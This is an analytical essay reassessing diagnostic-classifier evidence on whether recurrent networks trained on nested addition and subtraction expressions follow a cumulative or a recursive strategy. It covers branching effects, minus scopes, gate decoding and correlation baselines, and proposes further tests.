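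Hupkes and colleagues say in their extended abstract that this variable "plays no role in the recursive strategy". The recursive program never computes a number's sign in the whole expression, but it stores enough information to do so, because the cumulative mode is the product of the program's current mode and all the modes on its stack. At step 8 of the worked example, (5 - ((2 - 3) + 7)), the current mode is minus and the stack contains plus, minus and plus. The two minuses cancel, so the cumulative mode is plus.

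A linear classifier can't compute such a product of signs in general. It can copy a single varying sign, but with two it would have to answer plus when they match and minus when they differ, and no single threshold on a weighted sum does that. So if a network stored only the recursive program's modes, each in its own unit, the decoder should fail where one minus sign governs another. This can happen in many L4 and L5 expressions, so an accuracy close to 1 on them is evidence against such a network, though its strength depends on how often this happens in the sample.

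### Where the cumulative strategy did not fit

Hupkes and colleagues also plotted the decoded values for two random L9 expressions alongside the targets. The decoded running total followed its target much more closely than the decoded bracket result did. But the decoded values changed at every symbol, while the targets stayed flat for long stretches and then jumped. The program's total doesn't change at the 24 symbols in an L9 expression that aren't numbers.

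The researchers took this as a sign that the network adds information more gradually than the program does. Veldhoen and colleagues suggested in a footnote that a hypothesis with gradual accumulation would fit even better, and the 2018 paper repeats the suggestion. Testing it would require a third program with its own targets, which neither paper provides.

A smooth curve could come from a network that adds each number gradually over several symbols, or from one that adds it at once and a decoder that picks up unrelated changes in the hidden state. The plots can't distinguish between the two. At a bracket or an operator, the network still has to update its record of modes and open brackets, so the hidden state changes even if the total in it doesn't. The decoder's estimate will then change too, unless its weights happen to cancel out all of these other changes.

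The running-total decoder also did much worse on fully right-branching expressions than on fully left-branching ones, which is relevant to whether the network's errors fit the strategy.

Veldhoen and colleagues also reported relatively high errors on the shortest expressions, on L1 for the result and on L2 for the mode, and concluded that the network deviates from the cumulative strategy "at least at some points". The 2018 paper doesn't mention either finding. If both papers describe the same measurement, the mode error on L2 can be at most 2%, because accuracy was at least 0.98 up to L5.

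The misfit on L1 is odder. The running total after a lone number is that number, and the decoder's error on L1 comes from just 21 hidden states. The network's readout, which is also a weighted sum plus a constant, has to produce the answer from the same hidden states, and the GRUs' task error is low on short expressions, so the number must be available in a linear form. But the readout only has to work at the last symbol, whereas the decoder needs one set of weights for every symbol, and L1 contributes very few symbols to any mixture of lengths. The most likely explanation is that the network encodes a lone number somewhat differently from a total in the middle of a long expression. The symbolic program stores both in the same variable. The misfit doesn't support the recursive strategy either, because the bracket result and the running total are identical on L1 and L2.

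### What the researchers concluded

All of these figures describe the same single GRU, and the later publications repeat them without replicating them.

The researchers concluded from the error on the bracket result that it "appears unlikely that the network implements a fully recursive strategy" with a stack of intermediate results. The word "fully" leaves open whether the network sets a result aside in some brackets but not in others. A decoder for the result stack might have shown whether it does.

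In discussing the decoding results, Hupkes and colleagues write that the GRU follows a strategy that "roughly approximates" the cumulative one but deviates from it in details. In the same paper's conclusions, they make the stronger and broader claim that the strategy of "the successful networks" is "very similar" to the cumulative one.

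## Do the networks' errors fit the cumulative strategy?

A hypothesis about how a network works should also account for its mistakes. The recursive and cumulative programs use memory differently depending on how an expression branches, so the expressions the GRU got wrong can help show which strategy it follows. The researchers first interpreted its errors as support for the cumulative strategy, but within a year they described the same errors as a mismatch with it.

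### Two kinds of error on right-branching expressions

The best GRU's task error was much higher on L9R than on L9L. Veldhoen et al. and Hupkes et al. both plot the errors on a logarithmic scale without giving the values. Paperno (2018), in *Limitations in learning an interpreted language with recurrent models*, found the same pattern on another task, where an LSTM generalised to new left-branching phrases but stayed near chance on right-branching ones.

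The tree-structured network did worse on deep expressions, whether they branched left or right. Expressions in L9L and L9R are all eight brackets deep, the maximum for nine numbers, while an evenly branching L9 expression needs only four levels. In both sets, a number in the innermost bracket passes through the network's learned function eight times, and Veldhoen and colleagues note that noise may build up over these passes.

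The GRU's higher task error on L9R than on L9L fits both the cumulative and the recursive strategy. A recursive program that reads from left to right has seven numbers pending in L9R and only zeros in L9L, so with an imperfect memory it would also do worse on L9R. The tree-structured network's symmetrical errors don't rule out a recursive GRU, because that network never has to hold an unfinished result while waiting for later symbols.

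The second finding is that decoding error, the error in decoding the cumulative strategy's intermediate values, was very low on L9L and much higher on L9R. Decoding error and task error need not occur together. A network could keep a perfect running total but make mistakes in the final readout, or reach the right answer without a running total. Since both errors are high on L9R, the mistakes probably start while the network is still processing the expression.

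The decoding error isn't independent of the task error, though. The decoder's targets come from a program that makes no mistakes. If the GRU subtracts a number that it should have added, its total is wrong from then on, and a decoder that reads this total accurately will still miss the target. Some of the decoding error on L9R may therefore come from the GRU's mistakes on the task. The decoding error doesn't show that the GRU stops keeping a running total when an expression branches to the right.

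### What the strategy explains

According to Hupkes and colleagues, the cumulative strategy explains the GRU's high accuracy on new expressions, its generalisation to expressions longer than those in training, and the mild decline in its accuracy as expressions get longer.

The first two features do follow from the strategy. The cumulative program applies the same rules at every symbol, however long the expression is and whether or not it appeared in training. But the recursive program does too, so these features aren't evidence for one strategy over the other.

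Explaining the mild decline takes an extra assumption, because a program that makes no mistakes doesn't get worse with length. If each number enters the total with a small random error, the mean squared error grows in proportion to how many numbers there are, which would look like a mild decline. An imperfect recursive program would also decline, perhaps faster, since it has more results to hold as the nesting gets deeper. This possible difference is probably the best argument for counting the mild decline in favour of the cumulative strategy, but testing it would require adding the same noise to both programs and comparing them, which the papers don't do. The decline is also mild only on average over random shapes, and the strategy needs to explain the exception, L9R.

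### From "consistent" to "inconsistent"

In 2016, Veldhoen and colleagues wrote that the decoders' weaker results on right-branching expressions were consistent with assumptions about how hard it is to use information on larger stacks. They reasoned that "left-branching trees can be processed strictly locally", unlike right-branching ones. They explained the task error similarly, writing that left-branching expressions let the network accumulate numbers directly.

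In their November 2017 preprint, Hupkes and colleagues call the same result inconsistent with the cumulative strategy, and they keep that wording in the journal version. They now argue that the program needs its stack for left-branching expressions but not for right-branching ones, so right-branching expressions should be easier. They don't mention in either version that the earlier paper had drawn the opposite conclusion. Both versions leave the mismatch unresolved, though in the journal version they suggest studying which structures and operators are difficult for the network, or looking more closely at the decoded trajectories.

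In the extended abstract of July 2018, Hupkes and colleagues repeat the three features that the strategy is supposed to explain, but don't mention the branching result. Hupkes returns to that result in the thesis and revises the hypothesis because of it, proposing that the network uses a stack only after a minus.

### One expression of each kind

To see which interpretation is right, we trace the cumulative program through ((8 - 5) - 7), which equals -4, and (8 - (5 - 7)), which equals 10. The table shows the running total, the mode and the mode stack after each symbol.

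| Step | Left-branching symbol | Total | Mode | Stack | Right-branching symbol | Total | Mode | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 0 | + | + | ( | 0 | + | + |
| 2 | ( | 0 | + | + + | 8 | 8 | + | + |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | + | + + | - | 8 | - | + |
| 4 | - | 8 | - | + + | ( | 8 | - | + - |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | - | + + | 5 | 3 | - | + - |
| 6 | ) | 3 | + | + | - | 3 | + | + - |
| 7 | - | 3 | - | + | 7 | 10 | + | + - |
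| 8 | 7 | -4 | - | + | ) | 10 | - | + |
| 9 | ) | -4 | + | empty | ) | 10 | + | empty |

In the left-branching expression, the program takes a plus off the stack at step 6 and uses it at step 7. Without that plus, the second minus would reverse the mode, and the program would add the 7 instead of subtracting it. So Hupkes and colleagues are right that the program uses its stack here. But every mode it retrieves is a plus, and each number's sign is the operator in front of it, so Veldhoen and colleagues are also right that this is a local calculation.

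In the right-branching expression, the stack is irrelevant, as Hupkes and colleagues say, but this doesn't make the expression easy. If we write each operator $o_j$ as +1 or -1, the sign of the $i$-th number in a right-branching expression is the product of all the operators before it:

$$s_i = o_1 o_2 \cdots o_{i-1}$$

The sign of the ninth number in an L9R expression depends on eight operators, the first of them 22 symbols earlier. The program has to store the product of their signs in its current mode, where a mistake persists until a second one cancels it.

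Both interpretations attribute the difficulty to the stack. The stack reaches eight modes in both L9L and L9R, so its size can't explain the difference. The difference depends on which part of the memory is unreliable. If only the stored modes sometimes flipped, accuracy would drop on L9L but not on L9R, as assumed in the 2018 argument. If the current mode is the unreliable part, we should expect the opposite.

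A rough calculation shows how large the second effect could be. A wrong sign on a number $x$ changes the answer by $2x$. The numbers from -10 to 10 have an average square of about 36.7, so each wrong sign adds about 147 to the expected squared error. Suppose the mode is wrong at 1% of operators. In an L9L expression, each mistake affects only one number, because the next closing bracket resets the mode to plus, and the mean squared error is about 12. In an L9R expression, the mistakes carry over and the error rises to about 50. A cumulative strategy with a slightly unreliable mode therefore predicts the kind of asymmetry the GRU showed. "Inconsistent" is too strong, and the 2016 conclusion was defensible, although not because of the size of the stack.

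### The bracket-ignoring rule

The trace also suggests a simpler explanation. If each number's sign in a left-branching expression is the operator just before it, a network could ignore the brackets and still make no errors on these expressions, including L9L. For (8 - (5 - 7)), however, ignoring the brackets gives 8 - 5 - 7 = -4 instead of 10.

The rule uses part of the correct sign formula. Only opening brackets can come between a number and the operator before it, so the number is always in that operator's right operand, and the operator always affects its sign. The rule leaves out any other operators that affect the sign, so it gives the wrong sign when an odd number of them are minuses.

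The GRU can't be following this rule all the time. If the two shapes in L3 and the two operators are equally common, the rule gets one sign wrong in a quarter of L3 expressions, which gives a mean squared error of about 37. Veldhoen and colleagues plot the best GRU's error on L1 to L9 on an axis marked only up to 20. The mode decoder's accuracy is also evidence against the rule. If a network remembered only the last operator, the decoder should get the mode wrong at 9% or more of the symbols in L4, assuming the five shapes are equally common, but it was wrong at 2% at most.

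But the GRU could rely on the rule in part. Suppose its answer is four fifths the correct answer and one fifth the rule's answer. The mean squared error would then be:

- 0 on L9L, where the two answers agree.
- About 1.5 on L3, which would look like success.
- About 21 on L9R, where the rule gets an average of 3.5 signs wrong.

A fixed blend like this would produce the right asymmetry between L9L and L9R, but it would also raise the error on L9 expressions of random shape to about 16, not far below the error on L9R. If the GRU's error on L9R was many times its error on random L9 expressions, its reliance on the rule would have to increase with depth. For example, it might combine the first two or three operators correctly and use only the nearest one after that.

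Training somewhat favors the rule. The rule is always right on L1 and L2 (6,000 of the 15,000 training expressions), gives the correct sign to about 85% of the numbers in L4, and requires storing only one operator. Gradient descent might find this partial solution early and then correct it only where its errors added substantially to the training loss. None of the papers tests whether this happened.

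Partial reliance would affect the decoders in the same way. In L9R expressions, the network's total would drift from the correct running total, so the decoder would miss its targets. The mode decoder would still do well on L9L, where the mode is minus only at a minus sign and at the number after it, so the network doesn't need to remember any earlier operators.

### Which errors would separate the explanations

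L9R would be harder than L9L if the current mode were imperfect, if the network relied partly on the rule, if its recursive memory were overloaded, or if its running total drifted at brackets. Each number in an L9R expression arrives six or seven symbols earlier than in an L9L expression, and the network has to carry the finished answer through eight closing brackets instead of one.

Rarity in training can't explain why right-branching expressions were harder than left-branching ones, unless the researchers' random generator favoured left-branching ones. If all shapes were equally common, the 3,000 training expressions from L7 would have included only about 23 fully right-branching expressions and about as many fully left-branching ones. The papers don't describe the generator in enough detail to rule out such a bias.

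The most useful way to narrow the possibilities would be to compare L9R errors on expressions with only plus signs and expressions with many minus signs. If all the operators are plus, the bracket-ignoring rule is correct, so a network that relied on it should do about as well on L9R as on L9L. So should a cumulative program whose only fault is to miss some minus signs. A drifting total would still cause errors, and so would an overloaded recursive memory, because the network would still have to hold seven pending numbers.

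Among expressions with minus signs, their positions matter as well as their number:

| Explanation | L9R, all plus | L9R, only the first operator is minus | L9R, all minus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket-ignoring rule | No wrong signs | 7 wrong signs | 4 wrong signs |
| Cumulative program that misses 1% of minus signs | No wrong signs | 0.08 wrong signs on average | About 0.34 wrong signs on average |
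| Overloaded recursive memory | Errors | Errors | Errors |
| Drifting running total | Errors | Errors | Errors |

The first row describes the rule on its own. A network that relied on the rule only partly would make smaller errors, but a fixed blend would keep their order. The rule does worst with a single minus at the start, because it drops this minus after one number. The program that misses minus signs does worst on expressions with many of them.

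The exact wrong answers would also help distinguish the cumulative program from the bracket-ignoring rule, provided the expressions are long enough. For (8 - (5 - 7)), the bracket-ignoring rule gives -4, but so does the cumulative program if it misses the second minus. For (8 - (5 - (7 - 1))), which equals 9, the bracket-ignoring rule gives -5. The cumulative program gives 7, -3 or 11 if it misses only the first, second or third minus, and gives -5 only if it misses both the second and the third.

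Because the GRU's answers are real numbers, a single answer would rarely match any of these exactly. A better test would fix the brackets and operators, vary the numbers over many expressions, and estimate how much each number contributes to the GRU's answer. A correct network would give each number a weight of +1 or -1. If the network relied one-fifth on the rule, the weights would shrink to 0.6 or -0.6 where the rule has the wrong sign and stay at +1 or -1 elsewhere. Missed minus signs would tend to shrink the weights increasingly towards the end of the expression, even where the rule has the right sign.

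None of the publications breaks down the errors by operator or lists the GRU's wrong answers. Hupkes and colleagues published their code, so anyone could run these tests on newly trained networks. The thesis examines the mismatch differently, using newly trained decoders to test whether the networks keep track of minus scopes.

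## How do the networks keep track of when to subtract?

A linear decoder could usually read the mode (whether to add or subtract) from the best GRU's hidden state, but as Hupkes's thesis points out, this doesn't show how the network computes it. The cumulative program retrieves the mode from a stack at every closing bracket. However, it uses the stack most in left-branching expressions, and the GRU did better on these than on right-branching ones. Hupkes therefore proposed a version of the strategy that uses the stack less.

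### Two ways to store the mode

The original program stores the current mode at every opening bracket and retrieves it when that bracket closes. We can call this the full stack. Hupkes's alternative starts storing modes only when a minus comes directly before a bracket, so we can call it the minus-only stack. The thesis describes it in words and a figure, without pseudocode, but two rules are enough to make it work:

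- At an opening bracket, store the current mode if the previous symbol was a minus or if the stack already contains something. Otherwise, store nothing.
- At a closing bracket, retrieve the newest mode. If the stack is empty, set the mode to plus.

Numbers and operators work as before. Once the program has started storing modes, it has to store one at every opening bracket, including those that don't follow a minus. In (8 - ((5 - 7) - 2)), for example, the bracket around 5 - 7 comes directly after another bracket. When it closes, the program has to return to minus, the mode it was in before the bracket opened.

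The table traces both stacks through (((4 - 5) - 1) - 3) and (4 - (5 + (1 + 3))). Both expressions equal -5, and in each one, the program adds the 4 and subtracts the other three numbers. The mode is the same with either stack.

| Step | Left-branching symbol | Mode | Full stack | Minus-only stack | Right-branching symbol | Mode | Full stack | Minus-only stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
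| 1 | ( | + | + | empty | ( | + | + | empty |
| 2 | ( | + | + + | empty | 4 | + | + | empty |
| 3 | ( | + | + + + | empty | - | - | + | empty |
| 4 | 4 | + | + + + | empty | ( | - | + - | - |
| 5 | - | - | + + + | empty | 5 | - | + - | - |
| 6 | 5 | - | + + + | empty | + | - | + - | - |
| 7 | ) | + | + + | empty | ( | - | + - - | - - |
| 8 | - | - | + + | empty | 1 | - | + - - | - - |
| 9 | 1 | - | + + | empty | + | - | + - - | - - |
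| 10 | ) | + | + | empty | 3 | - | + - - | - - |
| 11 | - | - | + | empty | ) | - | + - | - |
| 12 | 3 | - | + | empty | ) | - | + | empty |
| 13 | ) | + | empty | empty | ) | + | empty | empty |

In the left-branching expression, a new minus sign comes before each number that the program subtracts, so the program can go back to plus at each closing bracket without having stored anything. (Hupkes calls the stack "primarily" empty here, since the thesis's figure shows a minus on it briefly for each minus sign.) The right-branching expression has only one minus sign, which requires the program to keep subtracting until the end.

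The full stack is always the minus-only stack on top of zero or more pluses. Until a bracket opens after a minus, the mode at every opening bracket is plus, so the full stack gains only pluses. After that, both stacks gain the same modes. The proposals differ only in whether the program records how many brackets it opened before that point. The minus-only version reduces the largest number of stored modes from eight to none in L9L, but only from eight to seven in an L9R expression whose first operator is a minus.

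This explains why left-branching expressions are easy, but not why right-branching ones are hard. The program never uses a stored mode in a right-branching expression, so errors in the stack can't affect the answer. To explain the difficulty, Hupkes would need to assume something more, for example that a fuller stack interferes with the current mode or the running total.

### Minus scopes

A program with a minus-only stack has to know whether it is inside the part of the expression that a minus sign governs, and when that part ends. This part, the sign's scope, is its right operand. Hupkes trained decoders for two variables:

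- **Minus scope** ("minus scope1+" in the thesis) is 1 inside at least one scope and 0 elsewhere.
- **Brackets to close** ("close minus scope1+") is the number of closing brackets still needed to leave the outermost scope.

In (8 - ((5 - 7) - 2)), with each minus sign counted as part of its own scope, these variables have the following values:

| Variable | ( | 8 | - | ( | ( | 5 | - | 7 | ) | - | 2 | ) | ) |
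|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of scopes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Minus scope | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brackets to close | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cumulative mode | + | + | - | - | - | - | + | + | - | + | + | - | + |

At every number, the mode is minus if an odd number of scopes surround it and plus if an even number do. This matches the sign formula, because $n_i$ is the count of those scopes. The mode can differ from this pattern just after a right operand closes, as at the second-to-last symbol, but another closing bracket comes before any further number.

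Knowing that there is at least one scope isn't enough to determine the mode. The 5 and the 7 are both inside a scope, but the program subtracts the 5 and adds the 7. If all shapes and both operators are equally common, a network that subtracted every number inside a scope would give about 21% of the numbers in L9 the wrong sign.

The missing information is whether the network is inside two scopes, three scopes, and so on. Let $m_k$ be 1 inside at least $k$ scopes and 0 otherwise, so that $m_1$ is the minus scope variable. The alternating sum

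$$m_1 - m_2 + m_3 - m_4 + \dots$$

is then 1 if the number of scopes is odd and 0 if it is even. At the 7 in the table, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are both 1, so the sum is 0 and the mode is plus.

### What the decoders found

Hupkes applied these decoders to the trained GRUs and LSTMs, and reports results for the best network and the average for each type. Nearly all of the networks represented minus scope. The thesis plots the accuracies for L1 to L9 on an axis from 0.9 to 1, without printing the values. A decoder that always predicted "inside" would be right about 55% of the time on L9, since that is the share of symbols inside at least one scope (again with all shapes and both operators equally common). L1 has no scopes to detect, because its expressions are single numbers.

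The decoders also made very few errors in predicting the number of brackets to close. The thesis labels both results "binary accuracy", an odd name for a measure of how well a decoder predicts a count. Versions of the Keras software library from those years had a metric of that name, which rounded each prediction to a whole number and counted exact matches. If Hupkes used this metric, the decoders usually predicted the exact number of brackets.

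Hupkes reports that decoders could also infer deeper scopes, such as whether the network was inside at least two scopes, but the thesis gives no accuracies and doesn't say up to what depth the decoders could do this. These results matter most for the mode, because a network needs the deeper scopes to get the signs right when minus signs are nested.

### Which strategies fit these results?

Hupkes concludes that the network approximates the cumulative strategy and has found "a short-cut that only employs a stack when a minus occurs". The shortcut needs both decoded variables, but the recursive program and a program with a full stack also contain them.

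All three programs put their first minus on the mode stack at the same opening bracket and remove it at the same closing bracket. While that minus is on the stack, the program is inside a minus scope, and the number of brackets left to close is the number of entries from that minus to the top. If a network stored each mode in its own unit, a linear decoder could detect the scope by adding up the minuses and checking whether the total was above zero. We'd therefore expect good decoding of minus scope under any of the three programs.

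The brackets-to-close variable supports the minus-only stack somewhat better, because it equals the height of that stack. A linear decoder can't compute it exactly from a full stack, because it would have to leave out the pluses at the bottom, and which entries those are varies between expressions. But a network with a full stack could also keep a separate count.

A more direct test would be to decode how many brackets are open before the first minus. A full stack contains one plus after "(4" and three after "(((4", while a minus-only stack is empty in both cases. If decoders couldn't recover the number of open brackets at these points, it would be hard to maintain that the network has a full stack. The thesis doesn't report such a test.

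The modes on the cumulative program's stack are already products of several operators, so the number of scopes depends on how often the sign changes from one entry to the next. If a network had one unit per stored mode, a linear decoder couldn't in general tell whether there were at least two scopes. If the network instead stored the operator before each bracket, as the recursive program does, the decoder could tell this but couldn't read the mode. With one unit for each variable $m_k$, a linear decoder could read both. The best GRU may therefore use something like these variables instead of a literal stack of modes, but without accuracies for the deeper scopes this is only a possibility.

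The only decoding results for the LSTMs are for the scope variables. They show that the LSTMs keep track of minus signs across brackets. Any strategy that solves the task must do this, so the results don't show whether the LSTMs use the cumulative strategy or the recursive one.

### What the bracket-ignoring rule predicts

A network that ignored the brackets would only need to store the last operator. In left-branching expressions, this is also enough to track minus scope, because each scope contains a single number. In other expressions, the network would treat the scope as ended at the first plus inside it. In (4 - (5 + (1 + 3))), it would treat the 1 and the 3 as outside any scope.

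An L9 expression has, on average, nearly two plus signs inside a minus scope, and the decoder would misjudge each of them and the number that follows. Even if it were right everywhere else, it would be right at only 89% of the symbols, which is below the range of the thesis's plot. The high accuracies are therefore evidence that the networks don't follow the rule alone.

They don't rule out partial reliance on it. A network could do well on minus scope by registering the first minus and staying in its scope until the correct bracket closed, yet still get some of the signs wrong because it mishandled minuses nested inside. Decoding accuracies for $m_2$ and $m_3$ in right-branching expressions would help detect this, but the thesis reports scope results only by length, without separating left-branching from right-branching expressions.

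Grashoff tested transformers and concluded that they learn such a mixture, using shortcuts alongside a more complete strategy. Models with at least three layers could solve right-branching expressions that contained only plus signs, but they needed more layers for deeper nesting when the expressions contained only minus signs. In left-branching expressions, the models' attention weights, which determine how much each symbol draws on the others, often linked a number to the operator just before it. These results make it worth testing whether a GRU does the same, though they don't show that it would.

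### One unit or many?

Hupkes also looked at where the best GRU and the best LSTM represent minus scope. In both networks, the decoder gave large weights to several of the 15 hidden units, so the representation seemed to be spread across them. Knowing where a network stores information could help researchers reuse what it has learned, or keep it from losing old abilities when it learns new ones.

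In a masking test, however, a single unit in each network predicted minus scope almost perfectly. Hupkes set all the decoder's weights except one to zero, measured the decoder's accuracy, and repeated this for each unit. Hupkes suggests that the other large weights may reflect traces of earlier attempts to solve the task during training, a backup that makes the network more robust, or related functions in other units.

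The decoder's weights may also reflect the decoder more than the network. The size of a weight depends partly on how much the unit varies. A unit that varies by 0.1 needs ten times the weight of one that varies by 1 to have the same influence on the decoder. When one unit nearly separates the two classes, training can keep increasing the other weights to fix the few remaining errors.

The test shows that one unit is enough, but not that the others lack the information. Hupkes fitted all the weights together, so the threshold that suits their sum may not suit a single unit. If a unit's weighted value never crosses that threshold, the decoder gives the same answer at every symbol, even if the unit distinguishes inside from outside. Fitting a new decoder to each unit, or to the 14 units without the best one, would show whether the information is there.

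The thesis doesn't specify whether the GRU unit that passed the masking test is unit 10, which Hupkes and colleagues had picked out by eye as a possible marker of minus scope.

### Decoding the gates

A GRU that treats numbers differently inside a minus scope might show this in its gates. Hupkes trained decoders to predict five variables from the gate values of the best GRU: minus scope, brackets to close, the mode, whether the mode switches, and the running total (the "subtotal" in the thesis). For all five, decoding was more accurate from the update gate than from the reset gate. Minus scope and brackets to close were much easier to decode than the mode, and accuracy was very low for the running total.

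Hupkes expected the running total to be absent, since the total doesn't affect how the network should process the next symbol. The low accuracy fits this expectation, but it isn't directly comparable with the other accuracies, because the running total can take well over a hundred values in long expressions, while minus scope has only two. Even a decoder that came close would rarely get the total exactly right. The result for switching the mode is also hard to interpret, because the thesis defines the variable in one place as a change at the current symbol and in another as a change at the next one, which the network hasn't read yet.

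According to Hupkes, the difference between the scope variables and the mode confirms the revised strategy, in which the network computes the mode from the scopes. A simpler explanation is that a GRU computes each gate from a weighted sum of the current word and the previous hidden state. A single sum is enough to update minus scope when a minus arrives, because the network is then inside a scope if it was in one before or if the current word is a minus. But a minus also reverses the mode, so the new mode depends on a combination of the old mode and the current word that no single weighted sum with a threshold can compute. Several gates together could represent the mode, but we would expect it to be harder to decode from gates whatever strategy the network follows.

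The choice of decoder adds to the uncertainty. Hupkes and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that gates affect the network only through a multiplication and a non-linearity, which suggests using a more complex decoder than for the hidden state. But they warned that such a decoder might find features the network never uses, which the decoder could infer only because the network projects its two-dimensional word vectors into a larger space. The thesis reports weights for the gate decoders one gate at a time, which suggests that the decoders were linear. If so, the mode could be present in the gates in a form that these decoders couldn't read. A non-linear decoder wouldn't resolve this, because it could work out the mode itself from the scopes.

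The gates also differed from the hidden state under masking, since no single gate value predicted minus scope well. Hupkes explains that a hidden unit can send information to all the gates, while a gate affects only one hidden unit, so the network has to spread the information over many gates. An update gate does affect only one hidden unit, but a reset gate affects the candidates for all 15, and the thesis offers no other reason why no single reset gate predicts minus scope well.

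## Could the running total be easier to decode for other reasons?

The case for the cumulative strategy depends on comparing two decoders. Both read the hidden states of the same GRU, but over L9 the decoded running total had a correlation of 0.95 with its target, while the decoded bracket result had a correlation of only 0.52. The network's strategy may explain this gap, but it could also arise because one target is easier to predict, because training favours one of them, or because the decoders compute part of the target values themselves.

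### How far the two targets agree

The two targets are identical in left-branching expressions, so good decoding on L9L isn't evidence for either strategy. They differ most in L9R, where the decoder for the running total did much worse. The 0.95 could come mostly from symbols where both strategies predict the same value.

To check this, we need the correlation between the targets themselves. It is 1 in a left-branching expression and about -0.08 in the worked example, (5 - ((2 - 3) + 7)). In the two L9 expressions that Hupkes and colleagues plotted, it is 0.29 and -0.12. The papers don't give the correlation for L9 as a whole, but we can derive it if we assume that all shapes, both operators and all 21 numbers are equally common.

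Let $n_t$ be how many numbers have arrived by symbol $t$, and $m_t$ how many of them belong to the innermost open bracket (or to the whole expression, once the last bracket has closed). The numbers are independent and average zero, so the variance of the running total is proportional to $n_t$ and that of the bracket result to $m_t$. The targets have $m_t$ numbers in common. These have the same signs in both targets if the bracket's own sign is plus, and opposite signs if it is minus. Inside a right operand, the two cases are equally common and cancel out. Everywhere else the targets are identical. If $A$ is the set of symbols that aren't inside a bracketed right operand, the correlation over all symbols is

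$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{t \in A} n_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t n_t \cdot \sum_t m_t}}$$

For L9, the three sums average 41, 153 and about 83 per expression, which gives a correlation of 0.36.

The symbols in $A$ account for 41/153, or about 27%, of the running total's variation. If the published correlation also pools all symbols, the decoder accounted for about 90% of the variation. Even if all its errors were at symbols outside $A$, it would have accounted for about 87% of the variation there. The decoder's output must therefore have tracked the running total where the two strategies disagree, at least in expressions of mixed shape. L9R is only one of 1,430 shapes, so the poor results on it hardly affect this average.

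The size of the running total doesn't make it an easier target either. Under the same assumptions, a decoder that always answered 0 would have a mean squared error of about 170 on the running total but only about 92 on the bracket result. The decoder for the bracket result had the higher error even though the bracket result varies less.

The 0.52 correlation with the bracket result is harder to interpret. If the hidden state contained only the running total, the best linear decoder would still reach 0.36. Adding the number the network has just read raises this to about 0.40, because the first number in a bracket is that bracket's result so far. Traces of earlier symbols or a random generator that favoured left-branching shapes might explain the rest. The researchers may also have calculated one correlation per expression and averaged them, which would give a different baseline. We therefore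 can't conclude from the 0.52 that the network is partly recursive.

### What training made readable

Training measured the error only at the last symbol, using a linear readout, so the network had to make the answer linearly readable there. Both targets equal the answer at that point, so training didn't directly favour either one. It also didn't require anything to be readable earlier.

It could still have favoured the running total indirectly. After the last number, only closing brackets remain, and the running total already equals the answer. A GRU that changes little at brackets would leave the answer readable over these symbols, whatever it had done before. The bracket result doesn't equal the answer until the outermost right operand has closed. But this difference can affect only one or two symbols in an average L9 expression, and seven in L9R, so it can't explain a large gap over all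 33 symbols.

A broader version of the objection is that the running total is the best guess at the answer from the symbols so far. Over all the symbols of L9, the running total has a correlation of 0.72 with the final answer, compared with 0.26 for the bracket result. If training encourages a network to prepare its answer early, the running total will be easier to decode than the bracket result.

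There is good evidence that the training target affects what a decoder can read. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained several kinds of network on the same sequences of two types of brackets. Some had to predict the type of the bracket on top of the stack, and others had to count the open brackets. Jiang then tried to decode the type of the top bracket from all of them, at the same positions. In the third of four layers, the decoders were right 96% of the time for transformers trained to predict the type, but only 54 to 56% of the time (guessing would give 50%) for those trained to count open brackets.

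For the arithmetic networks, though, this is hardly a rival explanation. If a network always has a linearly readable best estimate of the answer, it is keeping a running total, regardless of why it learned to do so. The important question is whether it has this estimate throughout the expression or only near the end.

A simple way to find out is to apply the trained readout after every symbol instead of only after the last. Its 15 weights and its constant come from learning the task, so nobody would have fitted them to either strategy. For (8 - (5 - 7)), the strategies predict these outputs:

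| Strategy | ( | 8 | - | ( | 5 | - | 7 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Recursive | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 5 | -2 | 10 | 10 |

If the outputs followed the first row, the running total would be readable without a separate decoder. If they followed neither row, the network might still hold a running total in a form that it converts at the end. Veldhoen and colleagues found a relatively high decoding error on single numbers, which suggests that the decoder's weights differed slightly from the readout's. None of the publications reports checking which row, if either, the outputs follow.

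### What the poor fit to the bracket result excludes

In an expression with only plus signs, a linear decoder could recover the running total by adding up the unfinished results stored by a network that follows the recursive strategy. Good decoding of the running total in these expressions is therefore not evidence against recursion. Expressions with only plus signs make up half of L2 and a quarter of L3, but only one in 256 L9 expressions.

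Minus signs make this much harder. Suppose a network stored the recursive program's bracket result in one unit and each entry of its result stack in a separate unit. Under the assumptions above, the best linear decoder would reach a correlation of only about 0.6 with the running total over L9. The observed 0.95 is evidence against this arrangement.

But a network could also store each unfinished result with its sign already applied. After "(5 - (2", it would hold 5 in one unit and -2 in another. The sum of these units is the running total in every expression, with or without minus signs, so a linear decoder could read it perfectly. The bracket result would be hard to decode, because -2 could stand for either a result of 2 with its sign reversed or a result of -2. The decoder's correlation with the bracket result would be about 0.50.

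Such a network would keep the brackets separate, as in the recursive strategy, and still produce roughly the two published correlations. The closeness of 0.50 to 0.52 doesn't show that the GRU works this way, because the 0.50 depends on an assumed mix of shapes and ignores everything else in the hidden state. The arrangement would also waste a unit, because the network would only have to add two signed values when a bracket closed, and it could have added them from the start. With 15 units and expressions up to eight brackets deep, training probably favours the single total. The missing decoder for the result stack would help to settle this. If decoders couldn't recover the 5 or any other set-aside result while the network was inside a later bracket, the signed version would be hard to defend.

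Failing to decode the bracket result doesn't rule out recursion either. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether language models have seen test questions in training, the consensus is that such failures are weak evidence that a property is absent, because they show only that it isn't linearly decodable at the chosen point.

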